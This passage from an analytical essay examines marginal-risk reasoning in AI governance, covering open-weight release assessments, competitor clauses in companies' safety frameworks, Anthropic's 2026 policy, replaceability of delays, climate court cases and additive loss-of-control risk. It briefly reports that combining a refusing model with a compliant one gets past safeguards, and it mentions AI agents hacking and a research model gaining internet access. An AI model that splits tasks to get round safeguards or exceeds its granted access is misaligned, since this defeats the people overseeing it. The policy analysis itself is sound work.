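Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on misuse and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk either way. This was a criticism of the people raising alarms, but it didn't prove safety, because a risk that hasn't been measured may still exist. The steps also don't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators had already added considerable harm in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent.

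They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgment was reasonable in early 2024 but no longer holds. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open model with those abilities would need a new assessment, because the six steps produce an answer for a particular model at a particular time.

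### Judging a release by what is already out

OpenAI used this kind of comparison when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, so they tried to build the most dangerous version themselves by training the model further on biology and hacking. They compared that version with OpenAI's stronger closed model, which OpenAI had not classed as highly dangerous in those areas, and with other companies' open-weight models. It was less capable than the closed model and at most slightly more capable in biology than the open ones. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what people could already do with open models.

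This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, when it relied on readers' ratings of credibility and a lack of observed misuse. Testing the worst version matters because anyone who downloads the weights can bypass the original safeguards. But the result is only a lower limit on the danger, because others may later use better methods to build a worse version than OpenAI's researchers could in 2025.

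Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a similar comparison for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that neither was among the most capable models of the day, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained the models further to bring out their worst abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

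Thinking Machines Lab called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, and the ease of adapting it, would make existing harmful abilities easier to use. This is the right thing to check, because two models can get the same score on a biology test even though one needs a specialist to run it and the other accepts a photograph of a failed experiment.

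The procedure is now turning into a standard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, recommends basing scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. It calls for the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for releases that surpass them; standardised tests and shared safety guidance for those at the same level; and only simplified evaluation and self-governance for those well below.

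This scale has a gap, because a closed model with strong filters is no substitute for someone its filters turn away. Suppose the best closed model could help design a weapon but its filters block such requests, while a weaker open model can help almost as well and has no working filter. The open model is below the frontier, but it may be the first one useful to an attacker, so its marginal risk could be large. Being "well below the frontier" is therefore a safe reason for light scrutiny only if the model is also no more useful to attackers than the other models and tools they can actually get.

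The framework's other recommendations partly cover this. It advises developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, to set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones, and to test again whenever the training data, methods, tools or mode of release change materially. It also warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases.

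### The competitor clauses

Companies also compare themselves with rivals when deciding how well to protect a model they keep on their own computers. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six differ a good deal in what they allow.

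| Company | What the framework allows | Conditions | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower safeguards if a rival develops or releases a highly capable model with weaker ones | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Lower safeguards if a rival passes, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | May 2025, since replaced |
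| Google DeepMind | Count rivals' abilities and safeguards when judging misuse risk, and accept security that matches similar models | The company's own assessment that the risk is acceptable | April 2026 |
| Meta | Set the critical threshold by what a model would "uniquely enable" | None specific to rivals | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Measure a model's help to attackers beyond available tools, including open-weight models | None specific to rivals | February 2025 |
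| Amazon | Measure a model's help to attackers beyond public research and existing tools | None specific to rivals | February 2025 |

Only the first three have anything like a competitor clause. Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with existing tools to decide whether it is dangerous in the first place, which is much the same as Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step.

Under Meta's wording, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release models that can each guide a terrorist through the same attack, neither model is uniquely enabling, because the terrorist could use the other, and so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the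 worker would have become ill anyway. In some countries the courts would hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the death. Meta's framework still contained the phrase in December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the companies' wording.

In 2023, Anthropic's clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and required the company to consult governments before acting. By October 2024, a rival without equivalent safeguards was enough to trigger it. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would add little to the risk itself. Anthropic also promised to press for regulation, which is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's position on Sunday driving and has the same weakness, that the risky activity goes ahead even if the government doesn't act. Anthropic has since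 replaced that policy with a third version, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's one-sentence summary, which said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* is stricter, since it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. This prevents two companies with identical clauses from using each other as an excuse for dropping their safeguards entirely, but OpenAI could still end up only slightly more protective than a very careless rival.

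An earlier, less noticed passage in the same document lists "baseline risk from other deployments" as one of four things OpenAI's safety advisers consider when deciding whether any model's safeguards are good enough. That passage doesn't require a public announcement or a margin over the rival, so a rival's carelessness can affect an ordinary decision before anyone invokes the clause.

As far as OpenAI's publications show, the clause was still in force in September 2026. The company had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it applied the existing version and classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, contains no competitor clause, but it states that the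 older framework continues alongside it.

Google DeepMind's clause has survived with changes. Williams and colleagues trace it to version 2.0, of February 2025, while Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no such provision before version 3.0, of September 2025. They seem to mean different sentences. Version 2.0 made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence but let the company consider rivals' models when deciding whether to deploy its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, keeps this provision for misuse, on the grounds that deploying another model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards. For protection against theft, matching the security of comparable models can be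 enough, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a company to do better than its rival.

The companies have a fair point about competition. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. There is also a precedent in laboratory biology, where regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. But biologists work under strict outside supervision, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

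### When a rival's weak safeguards leave misuse unchanged

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company must show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The first is hard to show even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company knows far less about a competitor's model, and competitors may exaggerate what their models can do. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider may underestimate how many there are.

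Suppose the company gets both facts right. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the total risk from misuse would then stay the same, though they don't claim that the list is complete:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the rival's riskier model exists and that it can help them.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to it with little trouble.
- **No complementarities.** Using both models together gives them no advantage over using one.

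They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

An invented example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose 100 people want to use AI to attack a hospital's computers. A well-known company's model refuses to help, but an obscure rival's model doesn't. Sixty of them know about the rival and can run its model. The other forty have never heard of it or can't get it to work. If the well-known company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the sixty gain nothing new, but the forty gain a capable assistant that they already know how to use. The company would be right that the dangerous ability was already available, but making it easier to reach still changes something.

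The gap between the sixty and the hundred will shrink if more people hear about the rival's model or somebody builds a simple interface for it. State-backed hackers probably face no gap. So the first two conditions are most plausible for skilled attackers and least plausible for impulsive or inexperienced ones, who are also the most likely to give up when a model refuses.

The third condition can fail even for experts. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The weak model can divide a task into harmless-looking pieces, pass the difficult ones to the strong model, and assemble the answers. The combination succeeded at tasks that neither model could do reliably alone. A company that weakens its safeguards because another model already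 exists may therefore be supplying what that model lacks.

Some comparisons with a rival are still useful. If an equally capable open model is well known, free and easy to run, and attackers gain nothing by combining it with the first company's model, then that company's filter protects almost nobody from misuse. A company should have to show that these conditions hold before it relies on this argument.

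### Accidents and loss of control

All of this concerns attackers, who want a harmful result and will look elsewhere if one model refuses. Victims of accidents don't want the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain and gets good advice won't go looking for a worse model, so a company's safeguards against accidents are still needed even when a rival is reckless. Williams and colleagues point out that the harm grows with the number of people exposed, and they give psychological harm and assistance with suicide as further examples.

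Suppose a company's rival has 10 million users and has removed its safeguards for medical questions, and one user in a million dies each year as a result, or ten people a year. If the company has 50 million users and then does the same, it should expect another fifty deaths a year. Its marginal risk would be the same if the rival had never existed.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, looks similar. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, and note that a second could double it. If five companies each run one, and the models fail independently, the chance of at least one event is

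$$1-(1-0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

If all five models shared a flaw and failed in the same circumstances, the total could be much nearer 1%. It could also be higher than 4.9%, since escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour. Unless their failures are closely linked, each new model adds nearly its whole risk to the total, so someone who counts only added risk should be as worried by the fifth model as by the first.

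Google DeepMind draws part of this distinction. Its framework lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration when the company deploys a model that people could misuse, but not when the model could accelerate AI research or act against its users. For security against theft, the framework lets the company consider rivals' safeguards in all these cases. That is harder to justify, because a stolen copy of an uncontrollable model would add another uncontrollable model, even if the thief could have stolen one elsewhere.

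OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies to every capability category the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where models speed up the development of stronger ones. The requirement to avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk should block most uses of the clause in that category, if OpenAI counts all the risk from its own model.

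## The case that taking part is better than abstaining

If each new model adds nearly its whole risk to the total, a company can't defend building one by saying that it adds little risk. It can still make the participation argument that the world is safer with the company in the race than out of it.

Take again the five companies whose models each carry an independent 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, for a total of about 4.9%. A sixth, more careful company now builds a model with a 0.5% chance. If nothing else changes, the total rises to about 5.4%. But suppose the newcomer also publishes safety methods that the other five adopt, and each of their models becomes safer, with a 0.7% chance. The total is then

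$$1-(1-0.007)^5(1-0.005) \approx 3.9\%$$

The newcomer has made the world safer even though its own model is dangerous. Total risk would be unchanged if the newcomer lowered the others' risk to about 0.9% each. If its competition made them hurry and raised their risk to 1.2% each, the total would be about 6.3%. The newcomer's effect on the other five matters more here than its own caution.

### George and the keener chemist

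The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known story about this choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

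According to Williams, utilitarians would say that George should obviously take the job, because they judge acts by their total consequences. Williams doubted that this answer was right, let alone obvious. Utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, which Williams called negative responsibility. What George should do with his life then depends on how zealous his rival is. His opposition to these weapons becomes one more item in the calculation, and he must set it aside whenever somebody worse would take the job. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because it cut his actions off from the convictions he took most seriously.

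Williams agreed that consequences can matter. In his companion story, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams allowed that Jim should perhaps accept the offer, and objected mainly to the idea that this was obvious.

The objection applies most directly to an engineer who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build and gets a job offer from a laboratory. It applies less well to a company founded to take part. For such a company the facts matter more, and Williams made George's facts unusually favourable to taking part. George knows that if he declines, a keener man will get the job, and since there is only one job, he can keep that man out by taking it. But when a careful AI company opens, the less careful ones stay open. It may draw away some of their staff and customers, but mostly it adds a laboratory, as in the example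 of the sixth company.

George would also do good by working slowly. An AI company that wants influence over the others usually has to keep up with them.

### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic once committed to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment, citing a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this passage almost word for word.

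This is a participation argument, since it predicts a less safe world if the careful company stops. The least careful developers would plausibly set the pace, provided the company that stopped was at or near the front. The prediction about research is weaker. A company that stops training stronger models can still study the ones it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. But during a long pause, the company could lose the revenue and staff it needs for such research.

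The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models show that even well-resourced, state-backed attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour, but no particular level of safety.

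Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

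The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the company's Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

These rules are better than the competitor clauses of 2025 in one respect, because Anthropic has to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. But the rules only govern how the company decides, and nothing obliges the Board or the trust to refuse, however high the absolute risk. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covering a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information.

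Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. In its July policy, the company still described the situation that prompted the change, in which one developer pauses alone and leaves the world less safe, as one that "has not yet arisen". This suggests that it had not yet needed the special procedure, but the evidence is indirect, because a report could rely on marginal risk without anyone having paused.

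A table in an appendix lists what Anthropic promises to do depending on its competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
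| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models at the same time, and one of them is careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic is not far enough ahead, nor does the second, because one company is careless. The third may require Anthropic to copy a good safeguard, but not to wait for it. So the promises to delay don't cover a close race with one reckless competitor, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases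 outside the table, and since version 3.1, in April, the policy has stated clearly that it may do so.

### The race to the top

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on LessWrong. He thought that firm requirements had worked where they were ambitious but achievable, as with filters against misuse, but that requirements a company can't meet in time tempt it to decide that its models are less dangerous than they are, or that its safeguards are good enough. He would rather have a company admit that the risk is high than hold to a promise that distorts its judgment.

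That worry is reasonable, and Karnofsky was in a position to see how companies behave. But the new rules create a similar temptation, because a company that is allowed to go ahead when its rivals are close and careless has a reason to exaggerate how close and careless they are.

Amodei believes, more broadly, that by taking part a company can lower the risk from the whole industry compared with a world in which it didn't exist. One way is through what he calls a race to the top, which Anthropic's founders meant to start. In such a race, a company shows that a safe practice is affordable, and market pressure makes the others copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies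 almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In the example of the sixth company, this is the claim that the other five go from 1% to below 0.9%. Amodei's evidence is his observation of other companies' interest. It makes the direction of the effect believable for practices that cost little, but doesn't show how large the effect is.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Anthropic leads others to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. If even those practices are inadequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade.

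Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks the strategy still works from behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to let others lead. Amodei answers that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

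They also disagree about what the argument depends on. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei said yes, his case would depend on replaceability, and a reliable treaty would defeat it. If he said no, he would be claiming that AI development is worth its risks whoever else is involved, and would need to defend that claim directly.

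David Krueger's criticism of marginal risk as an institutional standard applies to Anthropic's policy even if Amodei is right about Anthropic. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The companies that pose those risks could avoid them, even if Anthropic can't. If five companies each assume that the other four can't be stopped, all five go ahead, and each assumption comes true because the others made it too. The promises in Anthropic's appendix are meant to prevent this, but a single careless company can keep them from taking effect.

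### Would others do it anyway?

People often speak of replaceability as if it were all or nothing. For a delay, one can put a rough number on it. Let $d$ be the time by which one actor postpones its own step, and $D$ the time by which the dangerous capability arrives later in the world as a whole. Then

$$r = 1-\frac{D}{d}$$

If $r$ is 1, others fully replace the actor and its delay achieves nothing. If $r$ is 0, the technology is delayed by the full amount. $r$ can exceed 1 if a delay makes rivals hurry, and can fall below 0 if one actor's restraint persuades others to wait longer.

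The one recent estimate of $r$ for a real case is close to 1. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled this delay in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is 5 to 7% of six weeks, so $r$ is about 0.93 to 0.95.

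Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which probably made up for some of its own lost progress, so rivals don't account for all of the missing time. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to the company from making its own model safer. Six weeks of security work may prevent a theft even if the rest of the industry reaches the same capabilities only two days later than it would have.

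An earlier case points to a larger effect. In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. OpenAI then started one anyway. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as saying that "probably the world gained a few months", though he is judging his own decision. If he is right, others did take Anthropic's place, but the delay was still useful.

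Two other pauses in 2026 bear on whether a careful company that stops will lose its place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents with its AI agents. It was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. OpenAI later said that it also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

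Neither company dropped out of the race. Anthropic released new models in September and November and sold shares to the public that same month. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day the press reported the six-week delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons. A company can evidently pause for a few weeks and stay in the race, but these cases don't show that it could pause for a year.

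Longer delays set a company back. Tech Trenches also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that each week a company waits, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. She also points out that OpenAI released Astra after its pause even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

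How quickly others catch up depends on who holds back. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so if one stops alone, its rivals offer close substitutes. If they all stopped, the nearest substitutes would mostly be Chinese open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of these about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) cites an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models and suggests adding two more, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while.

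Chinese companies might advance more slowly during a joint American pause, because they benefit from having American companies ahead of them. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. The Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, buy good training data more cheaply some months later, and copy methods that American researchers have already shown to work. China might therefore need longer to take the lead than the few months that both lags might suggest.

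The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to measure part of this effect. The top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The institute estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months by training on the output of American models. If that is right, slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, because an American company that kept a model private for six extra months would deny them six months of material to learn from.

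The evidence for this is thin, as ChinaTalk admits, so the estimate is only rough. It still weakens the claim that if a company stops, others will do the same thing at the same speed, because part of their speed comes from that company.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, goes further and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be valuable mainly as a signal, and the estimate of two to three days leaves that value out. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, but a pause that ends when talks fail would answer much of that worry.

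### Three climate cases

Governments and coal companies have made similar claims about carbon emissions, and judges have had to decide whether to believe them.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) arose after the United States Environmental Protection Agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that Massachusetts couldn't sue because the refusal had too little effect on the climate, and growing emissions in China and India would probably outweigh any reduction. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the majority held that a cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". The ruling settled who could sue and which reasons the agency could rely on, but it didn't order any particular limit on emissions.

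The Dutch government relied on an even smaller share when the environmental group Urgenda sued it for doing too little about climate change. It argued that the Netherlands produced only about half a percent of the world's emissions. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court reasoned that each country has to do its part and that every reduction leaves more of the limited amount the world can still emit. Most countries produce a small share of emissions, so most could avoid cuts if that were an excuse.

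*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) involved the closest argument to the claim that someone else will do it. A company that wanted to open a coal mine near the Australian town of Gloucester argued that emissions would be no lower if the court refused permission, because steelmakers would buy the same coal from another mine. Judge Brian Preston found that other new mines were not certain to take this one's place. He also held that the possibility of a mine elsewhere with the same unacceptable effects did not justify approving this one. He refused the project for several reasons, including its effect on the landscape and the community.

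Other judges have accepted the replaceability argument. In *Hancock Coal v Kelly* (2014), a Queensland court found that refusing a large mine would not reduce global emissions, because power stations would get their coal elsewhere. Preston's approach seems better, because the company seeking permission makes the prediction and knows the market better than the mine's neighbours do.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so the courts in Massachusetts v. EPA and Urgenda could simply add up emitters' contributions. Loss-of-control risks from AI are also nearly additive, so the Dutch court's reasoning in Urgenda applies fairly well to them, though less well to misuse.

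None of these courts had to consider a full participation argument. The mining company would have made one if it had claimed that its mine would make other mines cleaner. A judge would presumably have asked how many mines had already become cleaner, and whether they would have done so anyway.

### How to tell whether restraint spreads

The best recent evidence that one AI company can influence another comes from September 2026, when Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators access to its work much like an employee's, without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would do the same. His reply came within days and referred to Anthropic's proposal. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and according to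 Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised.

There is no comparable evidence yet that one company's delay influences its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer of 2026, but each had just had trouble with its own AI agents and might have paused without the other. Showing influence would require a case in which a company with no such incident changed its plans after a rival stopped.

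Companies could also help by saying in advance what they would do. A laboratory could announce that it will delay its next training run by six weeks if two named competitors do the same, so that everyone could see whether it kept its word. Staff at these companies seem to want something similar. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the American government to support the development of tools for slowing the whole field together. The letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

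Outsiders would have to be able to check such promises. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the run begin. Evaluators with real access could confirm both. Without them, a rival can't tell whether an announced delay is real, so it has little reason to respond.

How a rival responds also depends on what it wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It has four inputs: how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Depending on these, the players end up in one of four situations:

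- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause.
- **Preemption.** Both race.
- **Trust.** Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

Restraint by one side helps most under Trust, where a visible pause can remove the fear that keeps the other side racing. Under Subversion, it gives the follower an opening. In the model, that situation ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chip supply doesn't end it. Government statements offer some evidence about which situation applies, and they aren't encouraging. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's proposal, while President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and President Xi called it a Cold War playbook.

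Followers' behavior after a long delay would be better evidence than their leaders' statements. Suppose Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, and all the American companies then kept their new models private for an extra six months. If Chinese companies advance at the same speed regardless, the gap between the best public models should shrink to about one month. If they depend heavily on American models, or choose to slow down as well, it should stay near seven. A gap of four months would mean that Chinese companies had been delayed by about three months, half as long as the American ones. Researchers would then have to find out whether dependence or choice had slowed them, for example by checking whether they had postponed their own training runs. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for such a test, because current estimates of the gap differ by more than six weeks.

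## The case that the total risk is what matters

Defenders of a further step usually ask what would happen without it, while opponents start from the risk to the people in danger. Opponents argue that if several companies together impose a risk that nobody should have to bear, no company can excuse its part by pointing to the others.

In his post against marginal risk, David Krueger illustrates the point with laboratories that alter viruses to study how they might become more dangerous. Suppose one laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

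He is right, but someone who counts only added risk can agree with him. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic. Two of them, failing independently, have a 21.4% chance. The first laboratory adds 10 percentage points to the risk from the second, nearly as much as the 11.4 it would add alone. The two ways of counting diverge mainly when the individual risks are very large or the failures are linked. A commenter on Krueger's post gave an example.

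### Three developers

Krueger estimated that with three to ten leading AI developers, each would add between a tenth and a third of the total risk. He argued that dividing a risk of human extinction by three or ten would hardly make it acceptable. The commenter replied that one developer could add much less risk than Krueger estimated.

Suppose that several developers are each 80% likely, independently, to build a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides what happens. There is a 90% chance that it is fatal, and otherwise it protects people from any dangerous system that comes later. With *n* developers, the chance of disaster is

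$$0.9\,(1-0.2^{\,n})$$

| Developers | Total risk | Fall in risk if one of them stops | Sum of those falls | Risk assigned to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 72 points | 0 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 28.8 points | 57.6 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 8.64 points | 80.64 points |

Each of three developers can truthfully say that the risk would still be 86.4% without it, so it adds less than 3 percentage points. If all three stopped, the whole 89.28% risk would disappear, but their separate additions total only 8.64 points, so about nine-tenths of the risk is attributed to none of them.

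Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his simple estimate works better for smaller risks. For the five companies described earlier, each with an independent 1% risk, the separate additions sum to 4.8 of the 4.9 percentage points of total risk.

In the commenter's example, the developer's added risk of 2.88 percentage points is small only compared with 89.28. In a world of eight billion people, it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths. A developer that counted only its own added risk would still need an enormous benefit to justify going ahead.

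The excuse becomes much better if the developers succeed or fail together. Suppose the 80% is the chance that current methods can produce such a system at all, so that either all three developers succeed or none does. The risk is then 72% whether one, two or three developers try. Each of the three adds no risk, so by the added-risk argument even a trivial benefit would justify each in continuing, although together they impose a 72% chance that everyone dies. A standard that permits this can't be adequate by itself. Real developers are somewhere between the two cases, and Krueger expects their risks to be linked because they all use similar technology.

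Shared weaknesses can also raise the total risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than the one in a billion it would be if they failed independently. Shared flaws likewise make it less likely that one company will have a sound AI to protect people from the others' faulty ones. If three systems each have an independent 90% chance of being faulty, the chance that all are faulty is 73%. If they share the same flaw, it is 90%.

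Krueger drew one encouraging conclusion from the commenter's numbers. If a single project is this dangerous, each developer would prefer that nobody build such a system, and would go ahead only for fear that the others will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each developer would stop if reliably assured that the others will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would go ahead even if it knew that the other had stopped. But a developer that puts the danger at 2% rather than 90% may well want to go ahead whatever the others do.

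### Two gunmen

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a simpler version of the puzzle, in which two men, X and Y, shoot a third at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so philosophers call the death overdetermined. If X hadn't fired, the victim would have died anyway, and the same is true of Y. Anyone who judges each shot only by its own effects must conclude that neither man did anything wrong.

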